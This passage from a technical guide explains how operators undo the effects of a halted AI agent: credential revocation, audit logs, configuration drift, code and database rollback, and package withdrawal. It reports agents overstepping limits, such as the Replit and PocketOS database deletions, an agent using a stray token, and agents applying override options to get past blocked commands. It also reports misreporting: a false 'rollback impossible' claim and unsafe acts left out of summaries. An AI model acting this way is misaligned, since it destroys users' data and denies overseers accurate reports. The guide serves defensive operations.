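Revocation comes before repairs, but it also disables any cleanup script that uses the agent's credential. The operator can avoid this by creating a separate cleanup identity before the run. That identity should be able to cancel requests, delete resources that carry the run's identifier and restore saved settings, but not deploy code or create credentials. On AWS, it also needs its own role, because blocking the agent's sessions blocks everyone else using the agent's role.

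The work then has six steps:

1. Check that the cleanup identity works, and save any information that only the agent's credentials can reach, such as its list of remote tasks.
2. Remove the agent's ability to create credentials, open sessions and grant access to others.
3. Revoke its passwords, keys and refresh tokens, then block the sessions and access tokens obtained with them.
4. Wait out the longest delay that applies, then list all credentials again.
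5. Run the compensating actions under the cleanup identity.
6. Revoke the cleanup identity.

The second listing matters because an attacker or a surviving process can use the delay to create a new credential. Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's finding that deleted AWS keys worked for another four seconds, which was long enough to create one. Google Cloud advises looking for new service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys. The operator can make urgent repairs during the wait but should recheck them afterwards.

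Some services accept a cancellation only from the account that made the original request. In that case, the operator can block the account from doing anything except cancelling, cancel the necessary requests, and then revoke the account's remaining access.

Other programs may depend on the agent's key. Google Cloud usually advises distributing a new key before revoking the old one, which avoids an outage but leaves the agent's copy working in the meantime. If the operator halted the agent for misconduct, a short outage is usually the smaller risk.

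### The web shop's access key

The agent created the shop's 90-day key with the cloud login that the operator gave it. Anyone who still has that login could create another key, so the operator blocks the login first, at 14:13. A minute later the operator disables the key rather than deleting it, so it stays on the account's list as evidence.

Suppose the provider works like AWS and somebody used the key at 13:50 to open a 12-hour session. Disabling the key does not end that session, which would last until 01:50. At 14:15 the operator blocks all sessions opened under the same role before about 14:15:30. The shop's own deployment program also loses its session and has to sign in again.

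At 14:20 the operator compares the account's credentials with a list saved before the run. The audit log has a gap, so this comparison is the best chance of finding any other keys the agent created. The key remained usable for 14 minutes after the halt because the operator dealt with the queue and the sub-agent first. A second person could have revoked it at 14:01.

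## Listing what changed and restoring settings and cloud resources

After stopping pending work and revoking the agent's access, the operator can build the effect inventory, a list of everything the halted agent created, changed, sent or scheduled. A useful entry includes the resource, the account that acted, the time, the old and new values, and the evidence. No single record contains all of this, so the operator has to combine several and investigate every discrepancy.

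| Record | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool log | Each request, in order | What a script did after the agent started it, and anything done outside the harness |
| The cloud provider's audit log | Which account changed which resource, and when | Commands inside servers and databases, and often access to stored files |
| Resource tags | Which run created a resource | Untagged resources, deletions and changes to existing resources |
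| Drift detection | Settings that differ from the declared configuration | Resources that nobody declared, and changes that somebody has already reversed |

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The tool log is the natural place to start, but an entry may have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the returned data. From that entry, an operator can tell that the agent called the database, but not which rows to restore.

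The log can also be incomplete or wrong. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) compares the set of actual changes with the set of successful actions in the log, which should match exactly. A change with no matching success in the log means that the agent bypassed the logging, or that an action failed partway and left something behind. A logged success with no matching change describes work that never happened. If the agent had approval to change one target and changed another, the comparison shows one mismatch of each kind. An operator should also check the log's failed calls, since a failed call may have created part of what the agent requested.

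This comparison matches only the type of action and its target, so it would miss a change that matches on both but has the wrong value. It also ignores data that the agent only read.

A signed log can still omit events, because a signature can show only that nobody has altered the recorded entries. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore tests completeness against an independent record that every relevant action must reach, such as a mail gateway's log. If the web shop's agent logged 300 emails and the mail server delivered 312, the inventory is missing 12 emails.

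An agent's closing summary is even weaker evidence of what changed. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as missing files and web pages. The agents behaved unsafely in 1,297 of 2,000 runs, and in half of those they did not report it to the user.

### Searching the cloud provider's records

An agent can change cloud resources through a website, a command line or a program, but each route calls the provider's programming interface. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses the provider's log of these calls because it covers every route. The log is tedious to read because it includes redundant calls, short-lived resources and out-of-order entries.

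The operator should search the log for each identity the agent used: its own account, any key it created, the sessions opened with that key and its sub-agents' accounts. This is much easier if each agent has its own key, as Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. When an agent uses a person's account, the log may not show which of them took an action.

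AWS automatically keeps a record of every customer's management events from the past 90 days, such as creating a server or changing a permission, according to *Working with CloudTrail event history*. The record does not include data events, such as reading a stored file. Each search covers one account and one region and accepts one filter besides the time range, so checking four identities in 15 regions takes 60 searches. Entries typically appear within five minutes of the call, according to AWS, so the operator should repeat the search a little later.

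Google Cloud has a similar split. Customers cannot switch off its records of administrative changes, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Its records of access to data are off by default for every service except the BigQuery database, according to *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. An operator who keeps the defaults may therefore learn that an agent made a storage folder public, but not who read the files.

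Tags are labels on cloud resources. If the harness or the provider automatically tags each resource with the run's identifier, one search can find most of what the agent created. An agent that has to add the tag itself may omit it. A tag is weak grounds for deleting a resource, because a colleague who copied the agent's server may have copied its tag too.

### The web shop's missing 25 minutes

The shop's operator switches audit logging back on at 14:16, after blocking the agent's login, key and sessions. The gap in the log began at 13:35, so it covers the last 25 minutes of the agent's run and the 16 minutes after it stopped, when the sub-agent or someone with the key could still act.

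Some of the record of the agent's changes can be recovered if the provider works like AWS, which automatically keeps a 90-day history that customers cannot edit. This history continues even if a customer's own log is stopped. It might show that the agent started the 12 servers at 13:40 and opened the firewall rule at 13:42. It would also show that the agent created the access key and changed the logging setting.

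The history would not show the command that dropped the database column, the files anyone read from storage, or the commands anyone ran on the servers. The operator has to look for these in the database's own log, the mail server's history, file timestamps and network records. The operator should list whatever remains unknown as its own entry in the inventory, for example "13:35 to 14:16, reads from customer storage, no record". Otherwise a later reader may take the missing entries to mean that there were no effects.

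### Comparing the live system with its declared configuration

Many companies use infrastructure as code, which means they describe their servers, networks and settings in files. A tool such as Terraform or AWS CloudFormation then makes the cloud match the files. Any difference between the files and the cloud is called drift, and checking for it is called drift detection.

Drift detection is good at finding changed settings on resources that the tool already manages, but not at finding new resources. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, and Yang and colleagues explain that it cannot detect anything created another way. If the agent rented its 12 servers from the command line, Terraform would report nothing wrong while the shop kept paying for them. Some commercial tools scan the whole account instead, but this takes many calls to the provider and can exceed its rate limits. Comparing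 a list of resources saved before the run with one made afterwards takes fewer calls.

Even on managed resources, the comparison can miss changes. AWS says CloudFormation's newer drift comparison doesn't support every type of resource. For passwords and other secrets, it compares the files with the last deployed value, not the one now in use, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had changed a password. Using an AI agent to do the checking adds another risk, since *RIVA* (2026) reports lower accuracy when the checking tools return wrong output.

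An agent may also have edited the files themselves, so that a dangerous setting matches its declaration and no drift appears. The shop's agent merged a code change at 13:20, so the operator should compare the live system with the files as they were before the run began at 13:10.

### How often agents and AI-written code loosen security

Unlike a dropped database column, which soon causes errors and complaints, a firewall rule opened for a test causes neither, because everything that worked before still works. The same is true of storage made public, overly broad permissions, a skipped security check in a build pipeline, and disabled logging, alerts, encryption or multi-factor login.

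Jha and colleagues found some direct evidence of agents doing this when they ran GPT-5 in four harnesses and counted behaviour of medium or high severity. In 144 runs where the agent met a protected or unreadable file, they recorded 13 changes to access controls. All 13 came from two of the harnesses, so the software around the model evidently matters. In 552 runs with a missing web page or a limit on requests, they recorded 94 cases of weakened connection security. The access changes matter more for cleanup, since a weakened connection may last for only one request. Every run contained a deliberately introduced error, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

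In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three security scanners on 1,196 infrastructure code files written by 12 model configurations and 634 written by people. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the AI-written ones had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as those written by people. The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource and 1.4 for files with twenty or more, where the difference was not statistically significant.

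That comparison overstates how often models make insecure choices without being asked, because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. With those prompts excluded, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Shaw says the prompts cannot isolate the models' default behaviour. The models also answered in one attempt without tools, whereas an agent could run a scanner and correct its work.

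*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) found that 44% of ChatGPT's outputs and 34% of Gemini's had security flaws without any warning, even when prompts explicitly requested secure code. Coding agents may also publish keys by mistake. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* cites figures from the security company GitGuardian that put the leak rate at 3.2% for public code changes co-written by Claude Code and 1.5% for all public changes. The figures don't show whether the agent or the person added the keys.

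A clean scan doesn't prove that a setting is safe. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran two scanners on code that Claude Opus 4 wrote with detailed security instructions. The pass rate was 92.5% with one scanner and 23.1% with the other.

### Repairing the most exposed settings first

The operator should repair weakened settings in order of how many people could exploit them and how easily. The order below is a starting point. For example, a public folder of product photographs can wait if the agent has also given every employee control of the payment system.

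| Order | Weakened setting | Who could exploit it | Where to look for signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging or alerts switched off | Anyone who wants to act unseen | Records that the customer cannot switch off |
| 2 | Public storage, or a firewall rule open to every address | Anyone on the internet | Storage access logs, network records and server logins |
| 3 | Multi-factor login switched off | Anyone with a stolen password | Sign-in records and newly registered devices |
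| 4 | Permissions too wide | Anyone who controls the account | The audit log for that account |
| 5 | Security checks skipped in a build pipeline | Anyone who can submit code | Every build since the change, after running the checks on it |
| 6 | Encryption switched off | Someone who copies a disk or intercepts traffic | Copies of the disk and network records |

The operator should turn on logging first, because this usually takes one command and the log will then record anyone using the other security gaps. If it would take longer, the operator should close public access first. Before each repair, the operator should save the current setting as evidence and check whether anyone has changed it since the agent did and may now depend on it. The operator should then restore the setting from before the run, which isn't always the strictest one. For example, a web shop has to accept visitors from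 every address on the port that serves its pages.

Restoring some settings affects only what happens afterward. Files written while encryption was off often stay unencrypted after it is switched back on, so the operator has to encrypt them separately. Restoring the checks in a build pipeline doesn't apply them to versions already released without them.

Operators should be cautious about having a model write the repair. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to fix one scanner warning in each of 96 Terraform files. The warning disappeared in 83.3% of cases, but the whole file passed the scanner in only 10.4%. Among 14 repairs to real projects that they could examine in depth, 71.4% removed the warning but left the weakness in place. In one recurring case, the model rearranged a permission that applied to every resource in a way that the scanner no longer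 detected. Fourteen is a small sample, and Flash-Lite is a lightweight model, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly. The operator should test the effect directly, for instance by trying to connect from an outside address after closing a firewall rule.

### Whether somebody used the opening

Closing a firewall port blocks new connections through it but does not remove an intruder who has already got in. On 23 May 2026, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, an attacker logged in to a decoy server with a weak password and planted their own login key within 22 seconds. On a real server, the key would have remained after the firewall was closed, and the attacker could have used it the next time somebody opened the port. A program left by the attacker could also have kept making outbound connections.

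Attackers find exposed systems quickly. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes a decoy at the University of Dhaka that was first attacked within an hour. It received 63,247 attacks in 12 days, of which only 14 led to attempts to download malware. The web shop's firewall rule was open for 34 minutes, from 13:42 to 14:16. At the decoy's average rate, that would mean about 120 attacks, though a newly opened port may attract fewer at first and a strong password would defeat most of them.

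Exposed keys can be worse, because anyone who finds one can use it directly. In APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), researchers left login details in public storage folders as bait. Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded them, and one found a folder, took the details and tried to log in, all within three minutes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that on 28 November 2025 an attacker found test credentials in public storage and controlled a company's whole cloud environment eight minutes into the attack. Owners are much slower to remove exposed keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) identified 1,748 working keys on websites, where such keys had stayed exposed for 12 months on average.

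The operator can use Zhao's method to judge the shop's case. One confirmed login by a stranger would contradict the claim that no outsider logged in through the open rule between 13:42 and 14:16. Supporting the claim requires a complete record of logins or network traffic for those 34 minutes, kept where an intruder could not have edited it. If the operator has neither, the claim is undecidable, and the safe course is to act as if somebody did get in, by rebuilding the reachable servers from clean copies and replacing every password and key stored on them.

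### Abandoned servers, disks and names

If the operator deletes the shop's 12 servers at 14:40, an hour after they started, the bill is $36, but if nobody notices them for 30 days, it reaches $25,920, at $864 a day. A delay that long is plausible, because AWS says that customers often don't notice a misbehaving script until the month-end bill. Forgotten servers also miss security updates.

Deleting a server may not end all the charges, because providers commonly bill separately for disks, backup copies and reserved internet addresses, which can outlast the server. The operator should copy any disk that may hold evidence, disable any rule that replaces missing servers, and then delete the servers and their attachments. Finally, the operator should list the resources again in every region.

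Names need attention before the deletion. The domain name system (DNS) directs a name such as fast.shop.example to a machine, often by way of a second name that belongs to the cloud provider. Microsoft describes how an attacker can take over a name after its owner deletes the machine:

1. The owner deletes the cloud resource but leaves the DNS record that points to it.
2. The attacker finds the record and sees that the provider's name is free.
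3. The attacker creates a new resource under that name.
4. Visitors to the owner's address now reach the attacker's site.

The attacker can then obtain a valid security certificate for the address and may be able to steal visitors' login cookies. Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* describes a group that took over addresses of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention this way and used hijacked addresses to send visitors to scams and malware.

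Storage names carry the same risk. In *8 Million Requests Later*, the security company watchTowr reports registering about 150 abandoned Amazon storage names. Over two months, those names received more than eight million requests, including requests for software updates. The Record notes that an attacker could have answered the update requests with malware.

Removing a DNS record before deleting the resource it points to prevents a takeover. Microsoft suggests putting a delete lock on any resource that has a custom domain name, as a reminder to remove the record first. For storage, keeping an empty folder under the old name costs little and stops anyone else from registering it. If a record has pointed to a deleted resource for a while, the operator has to find out whether somebody took the name and what visitors sent there.

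### Why reapplying the declared configuration can go wrong

An ordinary deployment from a good set of configuration files may not restore anything. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives the example of a developer who opens a login port by hand and forgets to close it. CloudFormation's standard preview compares the new file with the old one, finds them identical and reports no changes, even though the port is still open.

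A deployment can also undo an emergency fix. In another of AWS's examples, the files set a program's memory to 128 MB. During an outage, an engineer raises it to 512 MB by hand. A colleague who doesn't know about the fix later changes the setting in the files to 256 MB and deploys them, which halves the program's memory and may bring the outage back. Yang and colleagues found from interviews at a large cloud provider that engineers often bypass the files in emergencies because direct commands are faster.

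AWS (2025) added a preview in November 2025 that compares the old file, the new file and the live system. In the memory example, it shows 128, 256 and 512 MB side by side, so the engineer can cancel the deployment and correct the file first. This mode can also remove the forgotten login port. But it resets every drifted resource in the group, so an operator who uses it to undo an agent's changes may also undo a colleague's.

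Reapplying the files can also fail, or succeed without undoing everything the agent did. A resource that the agent created without using the files may occupy a name or network range that they specify, which stops the deployment partway. If the agent deleted a storage folder, the tool can create it again, but the new folder will be empty. If the agent edited the files, reapplying them also applies its edits.

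The operator should therefore start from the version of the files that preceded the run, preview the result against the live system, and use the effect inventory to decide which differences to remove as the agent's changes and which to keep as legitimate fixes and copy into the files. Yang and colleagues built NSync, an AI system that uses the provider's logs to do this copying. On 372 test changes, it produced a correct update at the first attempt 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary Claude agent. At that error rate, a person still needs to read each update before it is deployed. NSync is also designed to preserve changes made outside the files, so the operator has to exclude the halted agent's changes first, or NSync may write the open firewall rule into the shop's permanent configuration.

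## Reverting deployed code and recovering data

After the settings are restored, the shop is still running the agent's code and its database is still missing a column. Engineers use "rollback" for three different repairs, and each leaves some effects in place.

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting a commit | The source code in the repository | The live program, until somebody deploys again, and the data |
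| Redeploying an earlier build | The program that visitors use | The source code, so the next deployment can bring the agent's change back, and the data |
| Restoring data | The contents of the database | The source code and the live program |

Replit's *Data recovery*, a help page from a company whose AI agent builds web apps, warns that restoring a database doesn't restore the app's code and that rolling back the app doesn't restore the database. To return a live app's code and data to the same point in time, a customer has to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

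### Reverting a commit

Git's revert command undoes an earlier commit by adding a new one that reverses its changes. Later commits stay in place, unlike in Waghmare and Sufi's test, where moving the branch back removed a colleague's commit. If a colleague has since edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict and a person has to decide what the code should be.

A revert that causes no conflict can be more dangerous than one that does. Suppose the agent added a function in one file and a colleague's later commit calls it from another. Because the two commits touch different files, Git removes the function without a warning, and the colleague's code fails when it runs. The operator should run the full test suite on the reverted code even if Git reports success.

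Reverting a merge in Git can make a later merge of the same branch incomplete. A merge brings a branch, a separate line of work, into the main code. The revert removes the branch's changes from the files but leaves the merge in the history, so Git still treats the branch's commits as merged. If somebody later corrects the branch and merges it again, Git brings in only the new commits, and the original work stays missing. The usual remedy is to revert the revert before merging the corrections. The person who reverts an agent's merge should explain this in the commit message, because someone else may need the explanation weeks later.

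A revert also leaves the reverted changes readable in the history, so the operator has to replace any password the agent committed.

### Redeploying an earlier build

A build is the packaged program that a company puts on its servers. Redeploying the last build from before the agent's run is often the fastest way to stop bad code. It may take only minutes, and the build has already worked in live use. But it also removes every change others have deployed since, including security fixes. The operator should pause automatic deployments until somebody has reverted the agent's commit, or the next unrelated change will put the agent's code back on the servers.

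The operator needs the original package, because rebuilding from old source code may pull in newer versions of its libraries. Even the original package can fail if it contains a key that the operator has just revoked.

Some visitors keep running the agent's code after the servers are reverted, because browsers and content delivery networks, which store copies of a site close to its visitors, reuse files until a set time passes. If the agent's code set browsers to keep a script for a year, the operator can delete the copies on the delivery network but not those on visitors' machines. Releasing the corrected script under a new file name solves this, as long as browsers fetch a fresh copy of the page that refers to it.

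Mobile apps are slower to correct. A developer generally can't push an older version onto people's phones, so the old code has to go out as a new release with a higher version number, often after a review by the app store. Some customers won't install it for months. Until they do, the servers have to either accept requests from the agent's version or refuse them and prompt the customer to update.

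The old code may also be unable to read data that the agent's code has written. Suppose the old program stores an order's status as a word, such as "shipped", and the agent's version stores it as a number. If 30 orders arrive each hour and the agent's version runs for 40 minutes, it leaves 20 orders that the old program can't interpret. Before redeploying the old program, the operator has to convert those 20 orders or patch the program to read both forms.

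### Staged database changes and feature flags

Developers can avoid most of these traps by changing a database in stages, adding first and removing later. To replace a column called "name" with one called "full_name", they would:

1. add the new column, which the existing code ignores
2. deploy code that writes to both columns and still reads the old one
3. copy the existing values into the new column
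4. deploy code that reads the new column but still writes to both
5. stop writing to the old column, wait, and then drop it

Until step 5, the team can redeploy the previous build at any time, and the data it needs will still be there. The last step should wait until nobody plans to return to that build, and a person should approve it. An agent asked to "rename the column" may make the whole change in one command, which leaves the previous build unable to run. Replit also advises careful planning for database changes that are incompatible with existing code.

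Software can help enforce this rule. The latest version of Prisma, a widely used database tool, labels every operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a team can let an agent make additions and hold anything destructive for approval. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes the labels and argues that warnings alone don't work on agents. When older tools blocked a destructive command, their error messages often included the option that would override the block, and an agent trying to finish its task would use it. Madden works on Prisma, but the argument fits how agents behave. Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's own password.

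A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new deployment. If the agent's change is behind a flag, the operator can switch it off in seconds and leave everyone else's changes running. A team can also limit exposure by showing the new code to only 5% of visitors at first. But switching off a flag doesn't repair data that the code wrote while it was on, and it restores the old behavior only if the old code is still in the program. The agent may also have changed flags, so the effect inventory should include them.

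### How much a backup can lose

The amount of data lost in a failure depends on the age of the last good backup. With a backup every 24 hours, a failure at a random moment destroys 12 hours of data on average and 24 at worst. Hourly backups reduce the average loss to 30 minutes.

Point-in-time recovery reduces data loss further. The database keeps a full copy plus a log of every change made since. To restore, it loads the copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment. If the system sends the log to separate storage every five minutes, an operator who loses the whole database loses at most about five minutes of data. If an agent has only deleted some rows and the log survives, the operator can stop the replay just before the deletion and lose nothing written earlier.

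To avoid overwriting changes made after the backup, the operator should restore it into a separate database and copy only the missing data into the live one. HYCU, which sells backup software, likewise defines recovery in *AI Resilience Part 5* as restoring "what should be true now".

Restoration also takes time. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours, not counting the time to replay the log and check the result. Backups can also expire before anyone notices the loss. Replit keeps 7 days of history for production databases on one plan and 28 on the others, so a customer on the shorter plan who notices a deletion on the ninth day has nothing to restore from. After a halt, the operator should copy the last good backup somewhere safe before doing anything else to the database.

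A replica, a second database that copies each change as it happens, can't replace a backup because it copies deletions too. In a case that didn't involve an agent, Google Cloud deleted the data of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, despite replication across regions, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. UniSuper had kept backups outside Google Cloud.

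### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had not realised that the app used one database for both testing and live use.

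The agent then falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Two months earlier, on 21 May, Soto's *Replit App History* (2025) had announced a feature for rolling back code and data together. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, and says the false report nearly prevented the recovery.

Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Lemkin's posts about the deletion (reproduced by The Stack) and the successful rollback (reproduced by LatestLY) are both dated 18 July, so the recovery probably took hours rather than days. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did so manually, while Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says that Replit did. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the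 company's checkpoints had reversed the mistake. Most likely Lemkin started a rollback that Replit's system carried out. None of these accounts mentions a permanent loss.

Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones and had the agent consult the company's documentation. Operators still shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether a backup exists. They should check the provider's own records or ask its staff.

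### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This erased the database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds.

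Crane first restored a three-month-old copy of the database. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined since the copy was made were missing from it, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

Crane wrote that account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. The account is reliable about the disruption but out of date about how much data was finally lost. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has "all their data" back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway keeps a second set of backups off site for disasters, and the agent's command had only made the ordinary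 backups look unavailable. In Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. Both figures can be right, since most of the delay came before the right person at Railway began work.

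Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also describes the recovery as apparently complete. In a later article, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) calls the credential an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been restricted. Crane, who created it to manage web addresses, says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, a token created for a minor task could delete the company's main database.

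Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the older interface. With that delay, anyone who noticed the deletion within 48 hours could have easily undone it.

### The Supabase reset of July 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reset the live Supabase database behind a developer's personal website. The developer had given the model permission to run commands and repair the database's structure.

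The agent used Prisma to compare the database's structure with its recorded history. Older versions of Prisma do this in a "shadow" database, a disposable database that Prisma empties at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent entered the live database's address where the shadow database's address belonged. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated set of files.

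Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news article, that the reset affected all 22 database tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and all its users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared completely because the outdated files didn't include them. In this case, the agent reported the damage accurately.

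The backups covered only part of the data, but the developer recovered most of the content from them and other sources, and rebuilt some of the rest. Neither account gives the time this took or lists what stayed lost. User reviews are probably the hardest part to replace, since a developer can rewrite a tool's description but not users' opinions of it.

### Copies outside the agent's reach

| | Replit | PocketOS | Supabase reset |
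|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent removed | A live database with over 2,400 records | A production database and its ordinary backups | The contents of 22 tables |
| What returned | The data, with no permanent loss reported | All of it, according to the host | Most of it, some rebuilt by hand |
| Time to recover | Probably hours | About two days, including 30 minutes of restoration | Not reported |
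| Who restored it | Lemkin, with Replit's rollback feature | Railway | The developer |
| What survived the agent | Replit's checkpoints | Railway's off-site copies | Partial backups and other sources |

In all three cases, recovery depended on a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. The PocketOS case is the clearest example, because one command removed access to both the database and its ordinary backups. No customer's token could access the off-site copies, which protected them from the agent but also meant that Crane couldn't start the recovery or find out whether it was possible. A company can protect its backups and avoid that wait by keeping its own copies in a separate account, under a login that no agent holds.

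The same weakness appears in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, where an agent erased two and a half years of a website's records together with the recovery snapshots, though that incident also ended reasonably well. An agent may not even have to search for a credential. In the incident behind Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent automatically picked up the live database's address from a settings file in its working folder.

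A backup kept out of the agent's reach also needs to be recent and complete. PocketOS had a surviving copy on the first day, but it was three months old. The owner of the Supabase site had backups, but they were missing some data. A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have helped that site, because Prisma emptied the tables without deleting the volume. Point-in-time recovery would have covered both deleted volumes and emptied tables, as long as the agent couldn't delete the log that recovery depends on.

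Halting the agent made little difference. A user's *Critical Bug Report* on Google's developer forum describes stopping a command from the coding tool Antigravity and then finding the database already empty. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read the command, let alone stop it.

Three incidents are too few to estimate how often recovery succeeds, so these cases may make it look more likely than it is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, describes the loss of months of work.

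### The web shop's code and missing column

Suppose the dropped column held delivery instructions. The agent's code stopped using it at 13:20, and the database's log shows the agent dropped it at 13:30. At 13:45 a colleague merged and deployed a payment fix on top of the agent's change. The shop takes 30 orders an hour.

Redeploying the build from before 13:20 would fail because the old code needs the column. It would also remove the payment fix. The operator therefore first repairs the database's structure, then reverts only the agent's merge.

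| Time | What the operator does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:25 | Pauses automatic deployments and copies the latest backup to a separate account | Nobody's next change can disturb the repair, and the backup can't expire |
| 14:27 | Starts restoring the database as it was at 13:29 into a separate copy | The live database keeps its newer orders |
| 14:30 | Adds an empty column to the live database | The agent's code ignores it, and the reverted code will need it |
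| 14:35 | Reverts the agent's merge, keeps the payment fix and runs the tests | The colleague's code may depend on the agent's |
| 14:50 | Deploys the result and clears the delivery network's copies | New orders include delivery instructions again |
| 15:05 | Copies the old instructions into the live column wherever it is still blank | Anything customers have entered since 14:50 stays |

Because the shop has point-in-time recovery, it recovers every instruction that customers entered before 13:20. With only a nightly backup from 03:00, it would lose the instructions for 310 orders placed between then and 13:20. The operator might find some of those instructions in the confirmation emails, much as Crane rebuilt bookings.

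Another 45 orders came in between 13:20 and 14:50, while the agent's code was live. No backup contains their delivery instructions because the site never collected them. Somebody has to contact those customers before the parcels ship.

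## Withdrawing published packages

The web shop's operator can repair the shop's own servers, but the library version the agent published is now on other people's machines. Withdrawing it prevents some future downloads but leaves every existing copy in place.

### How one release spreads

A package registry is an online service from which programmers download ready-made libraries. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, Python programmers use PyPI, and Rust programmers use crates.io. Go programmers usually download libraries through a Google-run proxy that copies code from its original repository and keeps the copy.

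Many projects accept new versions automatically. A project might allow version 1.5.0 or any later 1.x version, and the installer picks the newest one that fits. If an agent publishes 1.5.1 at 13:15, such a project can receive it a minute later without anyone deciding to use it. Libraries also depend on other libraries, so installing the average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages from other publishers, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Only 2.2% of npm packages contain scripts that run during installation, but npm runs these automatically with the user's full privileges. A harmful release with such a script can therefore do damage before the project's code uses it.

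Copies then collect in places that the publisher can't see:

- **Lockfiles** record the exact versions that a build used, and later builds use the same ones until somebody updates the file.
- **Build caches** keep downloaded packages so that the next build doesn't have to fetch them again.
- **Mirrors** are copies of a registry that other people run.
- **Container images** package a program together with its libraries, and keep the old version until somebody rebuilds the image.

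A lockfile prevents a project locked to 1.5.0 from receiving a bad 1.5.1, but it also prevents a project that has already locked 1.5.1 from receiving the fix.

Some people keep withdrawn versions on purpose. *X.js* (2026), a collection of tests for security flaws, uses a private npm registry to preserve vulnerable versions because packages can disappear from npm. For 37 of the advisories collected for *X.js*, npm no longer had the vulnerable version.

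### What each registry allows

| Registry | Can the publisher delete a release? | Milder withdrawal | Who can still install it after the milder withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Within 72 hours if no public package depends on it; later only if it also has one owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week | Deprecation, which adds a warning | Everyone |
| PyPI | Yes, with no time limit | Yanking, which makes installers skip the release | Projects that ask for exactly that version |
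| crates.io | Only by deleting the whole package, within 72 hours or, later, if it has one owner, few downloads and no dependents | Yanking | Projects whose lockfile already names it |
| Go | From the source repository, but the proxy may keep its copy | Retraction, which the publisher announces in a newer version | Projects that already depend on it |

Under npm's policy, nobody can reuse a version number, even after its owner has deleted that version. A fix always needs a new number.

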